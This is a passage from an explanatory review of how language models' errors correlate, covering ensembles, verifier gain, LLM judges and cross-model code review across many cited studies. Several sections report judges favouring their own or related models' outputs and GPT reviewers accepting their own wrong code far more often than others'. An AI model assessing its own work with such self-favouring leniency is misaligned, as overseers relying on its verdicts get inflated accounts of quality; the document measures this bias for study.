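| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124, judged ambiguous |

Most of the 10 GPQA questions could not be answered without their options (for example, "which of these is correct?"). Chen therefore screened the questions and kept 54 that could be answered without them. Under the usual majority rule, at least one model answered each of the 54 correctly. When an answer counted as right only if all five judges accepted it, every model got the same four questions wrong. The programming result changed once the grader accepted every valid output for problems that have several.

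The audit also reduced how much selection could add. On the June grading, the best model solved 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems, and a perfect selector would have added 11.2 points. On the corrected grading, the best model solves 98.8%, leaving at most 1.2 points to gain. Chen's average error correlations for these problems also came from the June grading, so they are no longer reliable. The correction page gives no new figures for Chen's comparison of same-developer and cross-developer pairs.

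#### Why the errors looked like a blind spot

A simple model of the data explains why the grading errors were so misleading. Suppose a share π of the questions defeats every model, and on the remaining questions each model fails independently with probability α₀. For a pool of *m* models,

β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ

If every model fails on the same 5% of items (π) and each fails independently on 15% of the rest (α₀), the share of items on which all models in the pool fail (β) is 7.1% for two models, 5.3% for three and almost exactly 5% for any larger pool. Adding models makes it less likely that they all fail on the same item by chance, but it does not reduce π. A Gaussian copula fitted to the same pairs of models predicts that β will keep falling towards zero, so its prediction gets worse as the pool grows.

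Chen saw this pattern in June. A version of the copula with a single average correlation predicted β correctly for two models, but for all 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction. This indicates a shared cause of failure, which is as often an answer key that no response can match as a false belief that every model learned. Telling the two apart requires reading the questions.

Faulty answer keys distort results for pairs of models as well as for pools. Suppose a strong model gets 2 of 100 questions wrong and a second model would correct one of them, a recovery rate of 50%. If five other questions have faulty keys, both models appear to miss those too. The first model then has seven apparent errors, the second corrects one, and the recovery rate appears to be 14%. As models improve, faulty keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

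Five faulty questions in 100 is plausible. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* puts the error rate of GSM8K, a widely used set of school math problems, as high as 5%, counting ambiguous questions and grading faults as well as incorrect answer keys. After corrections, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place in the ranking.

### A confidence bound on β

Because all-wrong queries are rare, β needs a margin of error. Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a count. For 17 all-wrong queries out of 330, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 8%. Using the lower end, a buyer could have concluded with high confidence, before building any router, voting system or cascade, that none would exceed 97% accuracy on queries like these 330.

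That statement would have been false, because the count after the audit was zero and the June interval excluded a rate of zero. The interval accounts for chance in which queries were sampled, but it assumes that the grading is correct.

None of the 330 queries was answered wrongly by every model, so the interval for β, the all-wrong rate, runs from 0 to about 1.1%. Its lower end doesn't cap accuracy below 100%. Chen uses a cautious estimate of 95.2% for the best model's accuracy, because the same data was used to pick that model from 67 candidates. Selection could therefore add up to 4.8 points, although the best estimate is 1.2. For the 54 science questions without options, a count of zero is still compatible with a β of up to 6.6%, so a modest shared blind spot can't be ruled out.

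### Large pools and small ones

A β near zero for dozens of models is weak evidence about the two or three that a system would use. *FinGREAT* (2026) had 44 models classify 483 passages from financial documents. Only two passages were misclassified by every model, but 27 were misclassified by both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first among the proprietary models.

| Pool | Share of passages all models got wrong | Highest accuracy selection could reach |
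|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| All 44 models | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The two leaders, Claude and Astra, made 35 errors each. Escalating Claude's errors to Astra would have corrected 8 of them, or 23%. Escalating between the two best Qwen models, which made 77 errors each, would have corrected 22%. Their φ was about 0.74, compared with 0.75 for Claude and Astra. The errors of two flagships from rival developers therefore overlapped about as much as those of two models from one family. However, the Qwen models were much less accurate, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of lineage. *FinGREAT* also notes that ambiguous passages may account for some of the shared errors.

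On 25 of the 27 passages that both leaders missed, some other model was right, though a router could not necessarily have found the right answer. When a test has a fixed set of answers, a large pool of models will often produce a right one by luck. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong would be less than one in a million. Real models don't guess independently, but a β of zero on a multiple-choice test is still very weak evidence of what they know.

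Choosing the right model for each question is the harder problem. Chen trained a router on the questions' subject and wording. On new questions, it captured about 9% of the possible gain over the best single model, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. This result also comes from the June version, which may have overstated the possible gain.

### Mixed models against repeated samples

A system can query its best model several times instead of adding a different model to the pool. A mixed pool's errors overlap less, but some of its answers come from weaker models.

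Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, argued for Self-MoA, a method in which an aggregator combines several answers from one model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, Self-MoA combined six answers from the model WizardLM and won 65.7% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers. Combining one answer from each of six models won 59.1%. WizardLM alone won 53.1%, but the other five models won only 25 to 44%, so the mixed pool replaced five of WizardLM's answers with answers from much weaker models.

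They also varied the mixture of models and the randomness of the answers on three benchmarks, then fitted a regression to the results. Higher average accuracy among the contributing models and more varied answers both improved the final result. Accuracy had the larger effect on all three benchmarks, by a factor of 1.4 on general knowledge and over 3 on a test of reasoning about code.

Self-MoA's reported average gain of 3.8% over mixtures on these benchmarks depends on knowing in advance which model is best for each kind of task. When Li and colleagues instead used the model with the best overall average for every task, two of the mixtures beat it, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

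#### Pools of similar accuracy

One of Li and colleagues' smaller experiments bears more directly on model family. Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were almost equally accurate on MMLU, at 66.2% and 66.4%. With Qwen as the aggregator, six Qwen answers gave 69.0%, three from each model gave 70.7%, and six Llama answers gave 71.3%. Li and colleagues count the last result as a win for Self-MoA over mixing, since all six answers came from one model. But the aggregator came from another family, and it scored lowest when given only Qwen's answers. This is a single comparison, and Llama's answers may have helped more because they were more varied.

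Another test began with 30 combined Qwen answers. Adding Llama then raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a DeepSeek model that was 5 points less accurate than Qwen reduced it by more than 1.5%.

Chen compared votes among different models of roughly matched accuracy with votes among repeated answers from the best single model. The mixed pool came from six models that scored between 74 and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers. With three answers on each side, the mixed pool was more accurate by 2.7 points on average. Chen split the data in 60 ways, and the mixed pool was more accurate in every split, by 1 to 5 points. The splits reuse the same answers, so they are not 60 independent confirmations.

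The advantage fell to 2 points on MATH-500, which was not statistically significant, and the grading on that benchmark later proved faulty. MMLU-Pro is less prone to such grading errors because it is multiple-choice. Still, the result comes from one group of models in a single-author preprint, and Chen considers the mechanism supported in one setting but not established.

Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models, regardless of accuracy. On average, a majority vote scored 10 points below the trio's best member on the harder questions and 2 points below on the easier ones. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. Mixing models tends to do worse when it brings in much weaker ones, and may do slightly better when the models are about equally good. Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues likewise note that neither repeated answers nor mixed models have proved best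 in every case.

None of these experiments compares a mixed-family pool with an equally accurate pool of different models from one family. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) comes closer. It tested AI agents that had to meet stated requirements on a series of missions. Two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed. If both copies failed equally often, the second succeeded on only about 5% of the missions the first failed. Using a different model as the second agent reduced the association between failures in all six comparisons. Choosing that model from another vendor did not significantly reduce it further. Because each arrangement received its own missions, the study could have missed a small vendor effect.

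## Checking answers with a model from the same or another family

A verifier has no answer key, so it judges answers using its own knowledge and reasoning and will probably accept a mistake it would have made itself.

The simplest verifier solves the question itself and accepts the first model's answer if the two match. Its false acceptance rate is the share of the first model's errors that the verifier also gets wrong, multiplied by the share of those joint errors where both give the same wrong answer. Shared lineage can raise both shares. In the earlier example with error rates of 20% and 10%, the related model was wrong on 42% of the first model's errors and the equally accurate unrelated one on 38%. In the Hugging Face regression by Kim and colleagues, estimated agreement on shared errors is about 54% for two models with the same company and architecture, and 40% for an unrelated pair.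 Multiplying the shares gives false acceptance rates of about 23% and 15%. These numbers combine two studies of different models, so they are only an illustration. Family appears to matter more to this kind of verifier than to a cascade, where only the first share counts.

### Judges that mark from their own answers

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when such a verifier grades other models. They took the most accurate model from each company on HELM, or with each base architecture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and used its answers as the answer key. A judge of this kind marks a wrong answer as right when it gave the same one, and marks a right answer as wrong when it missed the question itself. It therefore overstates a model's accuracy by

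(share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge is wrong)

The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. Some judges also overstated the accuracy of models from their own company by a large margin. With the illustrative figures above, a related judge would overstate the first model's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and an unrelated one by 0.5. Shared mistakes are enough to produce this gap, even if the judge does not favor related models.

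### Verifier gain

A verifier's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, argue that this says too little about a verifier's usefulness, and propose verifier gain instead. This is the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts, minus the solver's own accuracy. If the solver is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

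verifier gain = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) − *p*

Suppose a solver answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and two invented verifiers check all 100 answers.

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 79 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Verifier's accuracy | 85% | 78% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 84.9% | 96.8% |
| Verifier gain (points) | 4.9 | 16.8 |

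The lenient verifier is more accurate because most answers are right and it accepts nearly every answer. The strict verifier adds more than three times as much, but it rejects 38 answers instead of 7, and the system has to handle the rejected answers.

Lu and colleagues treat verifier gain as the improvement a system would approach if it kept asking the solver until the verifier accepted an answer. This is strictly true only if the solver's errors are spread evenly over the questions. If the solver always gets the same 20 of 100 questions wrong, asking again never produces a right answer to them, even the strict verifier eventually accepts a wrong one, and accuracy stays at 80%. If a system withholds rejected answers instead of asking again, verifier gain is exactly the improvement in the accuracy of the answers it gives.

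The researchers tested their interpretation on 144 pairs of solver and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairs, but the predicted gains could still be too large or too small.

### The comparison of 37 models

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights on nine benchmarks. Three benchmarks used generated problems (logic puzzles, Sudoku and matrix multiplication), two tested mathematics, and four tested common sense or subject knowledge. In the main comparison, 21 post-trained models (models tuned after their initial training on text) each solved the problems and then checked answers from all 21. Each verifier read the question and the answer, reasoned in writing, and judged the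 answer correct or incorrect.

On average, verifiers gained least when they checked their own answers, more when they checked other models in their family, and most when they checked other families. The pattern was clearest for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which were also the strongest solvers. Verifiers that solved the problems better accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their families, but slightly fewer from other families.

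A second check may add little because some models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Reasoning post-training, which rewards a model for reaching right answers, widened the gap between the gains from self-checking and those from checking other families' answers. It raised solver accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The post-trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers than the base models did, and gained less from checking themselves. Their gains from checking other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

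#### Stronger solvers leave less to gain

These comparisons change the solver as well as its relationship to the verifier. Verifier gain can't exceed the solver's error rate, so a strong solver leaves little room for improvement. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy among accepted answers by 26 points if the solver is right half the time, but by only 6.6 points if it is right 90% of the time.

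A strong model checks a strong solver when it checks itself, but many of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker. Post-training a model also improves the solver in its self-checks and does not change the solvers from other families. Part of each trend would therefore appear even if lineage had no effect on any verdict.

The false acceptance rate avoids this arithmetic, but stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. All three caught errors more easily in the work of Claude, the weakest of them. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's work than in either of the other models' work. Gemini may have a blind spot for its own errors, but because GPT-5 also had the most trouble with them,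 they were probably hard to detect for other reasons too.

#### Similar solutions

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly by comparing embeddings of each solver's and verifier's solutions. They used 12 of the smaller models, which form 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

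In an appendix, the researchers repeated the analysis using the average log-likelihood the verifier assigns to the tokens of the solver's text, which shows how predictable the text is to the verifier. Some solvers write text that is predictable to every model, so the researchers subtracted each solver's average.

| Slope against likelihood | Within families | Across families |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | +0.238 | +0.459 |
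| Verifier gain | +0.043 | −0.183 |

Because the solver's average is subtracted, the slopes mostly compare different verifiers on the same solver's answers. The appendix is therefore better evidence than the three settings, since solver strength explains much less of the result. The subtraction does not remove differences between verifiers, such as a tendency to accept more answers from every solver. Within families, the slope for verifier gain is slightly positive, although Lu and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the main ones.

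### What counted as another family

Lu and colleagues sorted their models into seven families, counting Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 separately and each base series separately from its post-trained version. Their model list shows that all four "DeepSeek" models are versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which started from Qwen weights. The original R1 was not in the study.

Of the 21 models in the main comparison, 17 belong to Alibaba's Qwen line or started from its weights, and the other four are Meta's Llama models. The study labels 324 solver-verifier pairs as cross-family, but in 188 of them (58%), both models are Qwen models or derived from them. The same is true of half the cross-family pairs in the similarity analysis.

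The result therefore doesn't show that a buyer should choose a verifier from another developer. If Qwen ancestry makes these models accept one another's errors, the related pairs lowered the cross-family average, and unrelated verifiers would do better than the study suggests. If the related pairs also had large gains, differences in post-training or solver strength probably matter more than ancestry. Separate results for the Qwen pairs would help decide between these explanations, but the published averages combine them with the other pairs.

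The family labels also affect the post-training result. The study counts a Qwen3 model that checks its own base version as a cross-family verifier, and the base version is a much weaker solver. The study's best-supported finding is about similar solutions, regardless of how the models are labeled.

### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

In all three settings, verifier gains were larger for the two mathematics tests, the logic puzzles and Sudoku. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes, without solving the puzzle. Matrix multiplication has no such shortcut, and verifier gains on it were lower. Factual questions have no such shortcut either, because a verifier that lacks the relevant fact, whatever its family, has little basis for rejecting a plausible wrong answer.

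*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) reports a similar contrast in small models that judged their own multiple-choice answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its AUROC was only 0.67. TinyLlama scored 0.36 on TruthfulQA, which is worse than chance and means it tended to express more confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it when asked to check its answer. But Phalod cautions that the two tests don't cleanly separate mistakes in reasoning from false beliefs.

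### Self-preference

Shared mistakes explain some false acceptances, but a verifier may also favour its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-preference as a model scoring its own outputs higher than others' when people consider them equally good. They also fine-tuned models on tasks that changed how well the models recognised their own summaries, and found that self-preference rose with self-recognition. They present this as initial evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference.

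A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may favor its own work, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra support for the judge's own answer as self-preference. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being better than the correct alternative and other models' wrong answers about 43%, a self-preference of 19 points.

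Across 37,448 comparisons reproduced from four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. The larger Qwen2.5 models often still clearly preferred their own answers, but on the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models'. However, the method would also remove part of any family preference if some of the replacement answers came from models in the judge's family.

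The other 89.6% still does harm, because the judge is voting for wrong answers, but it points to a different remedy. When the judge can't answer a question, it is likely to accept wrong answers from any model, so changing the solver would help little. Changing to a verifier that can answer those questions should help more.

Telling a judge who produced an answer can be enough to bias its score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written text, so writing style couldn't influence the scores. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of the true source. A system can avoid this bias by hiding the author from the verifier, as the fact-checking procedure of Pavlíček and colleagues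 does.

### Family preference

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 open-ended questions. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from the larger Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy was 41% and Llama 3.1 70B's was 51%.

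After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking, which they call affinity bias. However, their similarity measure counts shared mistakes, and a judge that marks from its own knowledge will accept those mistakes even if it does not favor similar models.

A more direct test of family preference is to have models judge which of two replies to an open-ended request is better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 such judgments, with replies and judges drawn from the same four model families. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a reply counted as half a win if swapping the order reversed the verdict. No judge assessed its own replies.

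To test whether judges prefer their own family, Awuni and colleagues held the replies fixed and changed the judge. The more obvious measure, how much more often a judge chooses its own family's replies than the others', closely followed reply quality across the four families (a correlation of 0.95). It gave Qwen a strong preference of 16 points and Yi none, and the panel ranked Qwen's replies best and Yi's worst.

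| Replies from | Share won, judge from same family | Share won, other judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four families did better with a related judge, by 6.7 points on average. Comparing the settings in the 37-model study has the same problem as the obvious calculation, because it holds the verifier fixed while the solvers change.

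Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce the preference. This evidence is helpful but imperfect, because the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the items. Including how predictable each reply was to the judge reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

The judges also had a larger fault, changing their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the replies appeared in the opposite order. The half-win rule cancels any bias toward the first reply, but it also hides family preference in those pairs, so 6.7 points may be an underestimate. The study covers older open models and no questions with definite answers, so it offers limited evidence about verifiers that mark answers right or wrong.

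### Preference leakage

A judge may favour a model from another family if that model learned from the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged comparisons between the students.

The preference leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is under its own teacher than its average under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average is 50%. Its score is 20%, because 60% is one-fifth higher than 50%. The published score averages this result over both students. Because each student's replies stay the same while the judge changes, better replies alone can't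 produce a high score.

In the table, the students are Mistral 7B models, and the data writer is the model whose answers they learned from.

| Judge's relation to the data writer | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Judge's output had trained the data writer | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series (e.g. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (e.g. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

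Training on a judge's output, directly or through an intermediate model, had more effect on bias than belonging to the judge's family. The first three rows are consistent with bias being greater between more closely related models. The last row is harder to interpret because the older judges are also less capable and may be less sensitive to differences of any kind.

The effect also depends on the teachers. All the figures in the table come from GPT and Gemini teachers. When Li and colleagues compared students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was about zero for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students, even though each teacher judged its own student.

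The judges could not reliably recognise their students' replies, but a small classifier identified with 82.4% accuracy which of the three teachers a student had learned from, so the replies did contain traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, the score for students of GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had a similar effect, and changing the wording had a smaller one.

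Preference leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, and usually higher on subjective ones, such as writing. It was also higher on programming, because a program can be written well in several ways.

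## Reviewing code with a model from the same or another family

A model checking a short answer only has to judge whether it is correct, but a code reviewer has to find faults in a long text, often several, and can add new ones if it also rewrites the code. Developers can already get this kind of review from a competitor's model. GitHub's Rubber Duck is one example. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) mentions another, an official OpenAI plugin that lets Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, call OpenAI's Codex to review its code.

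Xu and Chen also ran a pilot in which Claude and Codex analysed a real codebase and commented on each other's finished answers. For 8 of 20 answers (40%, 95% interval 19 to 64%), the reviewer made at least one point that would have substantively improved the answer. The pilot did not test reviewers from the same developer as the answering model, so such a reviewer might have made the same points.

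### Finding planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each of the 30 items, such as a false fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function. Reviewers then looked for the 150 errors under ten arrangements, with 90 sessions for each.

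Song distinguishes four ways in which a reviewer can be independent of the author:

- context: it has not seen the conversation that produced the work
- time: it reviews once, with no memory of earlier rounds
- structure: it is not subordinate to the author
- model: it is a different model

Whether the reviewer sees the original request is a separate factor. Song suggests that without the request, a reviewer has to judge the work on its own merits instead of just checking it against the stated requirements.

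The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. A perfect score is 100.

| Reviewer, in a fresh session | Sees only the work | Also sees the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 | 24.0 |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over a fresh Claude session that saw only the work was not statistically significant with either prompt. This does not prove that the two are equally good. Claude scored 27.1 when it reviewed its work in the conversation that had produced it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better. A second pass in that conversation scored 21.7, the only result significantly different from the fresh session's. All the reviewers missed most of the errors, including GPT-5.4, which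 missed about 60% in an average session.

The averages combine opposite results for code and documents. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside model (30 to 42) scored higher than all four with Claude (17 to 25). On code, the fresh Claude session scored highest, at 40.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.2 with the request and 29.8 without it. Song suggests that the model that wrote the code may understand it better, but this is a conjecture based on ten artifacts of each kind. Song gives no margins of error for these scores.

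Outside reviewers can also raise false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. A keyword search linked 187 of their 1,995 false findings to such gaps. In most of them, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool specific to the Claude author did not exist.

### Adding a second review

The value of a second review depends on how many new errors it finds. In Song's main comparison, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 session found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 7 to 22 points.

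However, the GPT-5.4 session alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude sessions combined, so part of the pair's advantage comes from GPT-5.4 finding more errors. On the 29 artifacts with complete results, one review from each model found 82 of 145 errors, and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance (interval −2 to 10). Using GPT-5.4 for both reviews might have worked about as well as using one review from each model.

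Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent (φ = 0.31). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points.

Song also measured overlap as the number of errors both sessions found, divided by the number that at least one found. It averaged 52% for two Claude sessions, 59% for two GPT-5.4 sessions and 46% for one of each. The lower overlap for the mixed pair is consistent with different models tending to miss different errors, though overlap can also be lower because one model finds more errors than the other.

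### What else differed between the reviewers

Song's experiment compares a Claude model's review of its own work with reviews by models from other developers. It includes no second Claude model, so it can't show how well Opus would review Sonnet's code. The outside models also differ in capability, with only one at each level, and GPT-5.4 is from a later generation than the two Gemini models.

Context and prompts vary too. Every outside reviewer started in a fresh session, so comparing one with Claude's review in the original conversation changes both the context and the model. The fairest comparisons are between fresh sessions that saw only the work, since their prompts were meant to be identical. But the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews ran inside coding tools that add their own instructions, while the Gemini reviews did not. GPT-5.4's tool could also read files in its working directory, and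 no record shows which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files. None of its findings mentions them, but that doesn't rule out access.

The records are a more serious problem. Song audited all 900 sessions and found that the 360 Claude sessions have no raw output. In one run of reviews in the original conversation, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so a model may not have written them. Song excluded that run and 14 failed sessions with outside models, and describes the remaining Claude records as unverified.

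An automatic matcher determined which findings counted, and nobody checked its results by hand. A finding that pointed to the right line could count even if it described a different fault. The matcher also compared the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, although 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. However, the main run may also overstate Claude's usual performance, because Claude found 56 errors in it, compared with 37 and 29 in the other runs.

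Song repeated the two-review comparison on ReaLMistake, a public dataset of errors in older models' answers. A mixed pair of reviews found only 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the model that wrote them (interval −1.2 to 2.2). This does not support the main result, but the models and task differ too much for it to refute that result.

### Accepting or rejecting finished code

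*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests whether current models can tell correct code from wrong code in real projects. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, gives a coding agent 20 requests in a row on one of 140 open-source Python projects and grades each result with hidden tests based on the developers' own tests. For each of ten models, the review experiment pairs each of 109 wrong implementations with a correct one that the same model wrote for the same request.

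All ten models then judged all 2,180 implementations with authorship hidden. They could write and run their own tests. Their average accuracy was 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
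| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

A reviewer told a pair apart if it rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one. GPT-6 Astra did this for 8.6% of pairs but, judging from the other figures, accepted the wrong version and rejected the correct one for about 7%. In most pairs, it gave both versions the same verdict. Opus 5.5 did better, reversing the verdicts for only about 4% of pairs.

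If 80% of a system's code were correct, about 82.7% of the code that Opus 5.5 accepted would be correct, a verifier gain of 2.7 points. GPT-6 Astra would provide a gain of about 0.5 points and would reject more than half of the correct code.

Models from the same family were clearly similar in strictness here. All three GPT models were strict, while all four Claude models, the GLM models and Kimi were lenient. Some of this difference may arise because the GPT models used a higher reasoning setting than the Claude models. Switching from a Claude reviewer to a GPT reviewer would catch many more mistakes, but only by rejecting far more code, both correct and incorrect.

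The GPT models were much more lenient with their own code. Each accepted 68 to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52% of other models'. Each also rejected 14 to 34% of its own correct implementations, compared with 45 to 61% of other models'. So the GPT models caught more mistakes in other models' code, but raised almost as many extra false alarms. Among the lenient reviewers, Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. For the other lenient reviewers, the gap was 6 points or less.

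These averages compare a model's own code with code from all nine other authors, so they do not measure a family effect. For a GPT reviewer, the other authors include two GPT models. Cuadron and Gupta describe the GPT reviewers as strict with every author but themselves, which suggests that their leniency toward their own code does not extend to related models.

The task was probably harder than ordinary review. Agents usually submit code only after it passes their own tests, so the obvious mistakes were already gone. Some of the code labelled wrong may also have been acceptable. In a separate analysis of 4,787 failed requests, a model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed 795 (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. The pairing reduces this problem because the same author had passed the tests in another attempt, but it does not remove it.

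### Reviewers that rewrite the code

A reviewer that revises a program can fix it or break one that worked. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted both outcomes on 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, running GPT-5.5, reviewed their own and each other's programs. They saw the problem statement and the program but could not run code. Without review, Claude solved 106 problems (91.4%) and Codex solved 83 (71.6%).

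| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Solved after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |

Codex's programs improved greatly when Claude reviewed them, but Claude's became significantly worse when Codex reviewed them. Xiang and colleagues conclude that developers should use Claude to review Codex and not the reverse. However, Claude alone did at least as well as every arrangement with a reviewer. Having Codex write and Claude review cost $0.44 per problem, compared with $0.23 for Claude alone, and solved two fewer problems.

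Capability explains most of this pattern. The reviewer's program is always the final answer, so a stronger reviewer tends to raise the pass rate and a weaker one tends to lower it. Claude did better than Codex as the reviewer, whichever of the two had written the program. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the direction of review from the gap in ability. The direct comparison between the two cross-developer arrangements was also not statistically significant.

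Comparing reviewers of the same programs gives slightly more evidence about lineage. On Codex's programs, the outside reviewer solved six more problems than self-review. By the kind of test Xiang and colleagues used, that difference would be significant only if self-review solved no problem that the outside reviewer failed. On Claude's programs, the outside reviewer solved ten fewer problems than self-review, which is significant. Codex still fixed three of Claude's ten failures, as many as Claude did, despite being much weaker on these problems. A benefit from different blind spots would look like this, but three fixes each are far too few to establish one.

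The instructions may have caused some of the damage. Reviewers had to return a complete program every time and never decided separately whether the original needed changing. In one case, Codex replaced a working sorted list with a different data structure that failed the tests. At least one of the fixes only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grader from reading the program.

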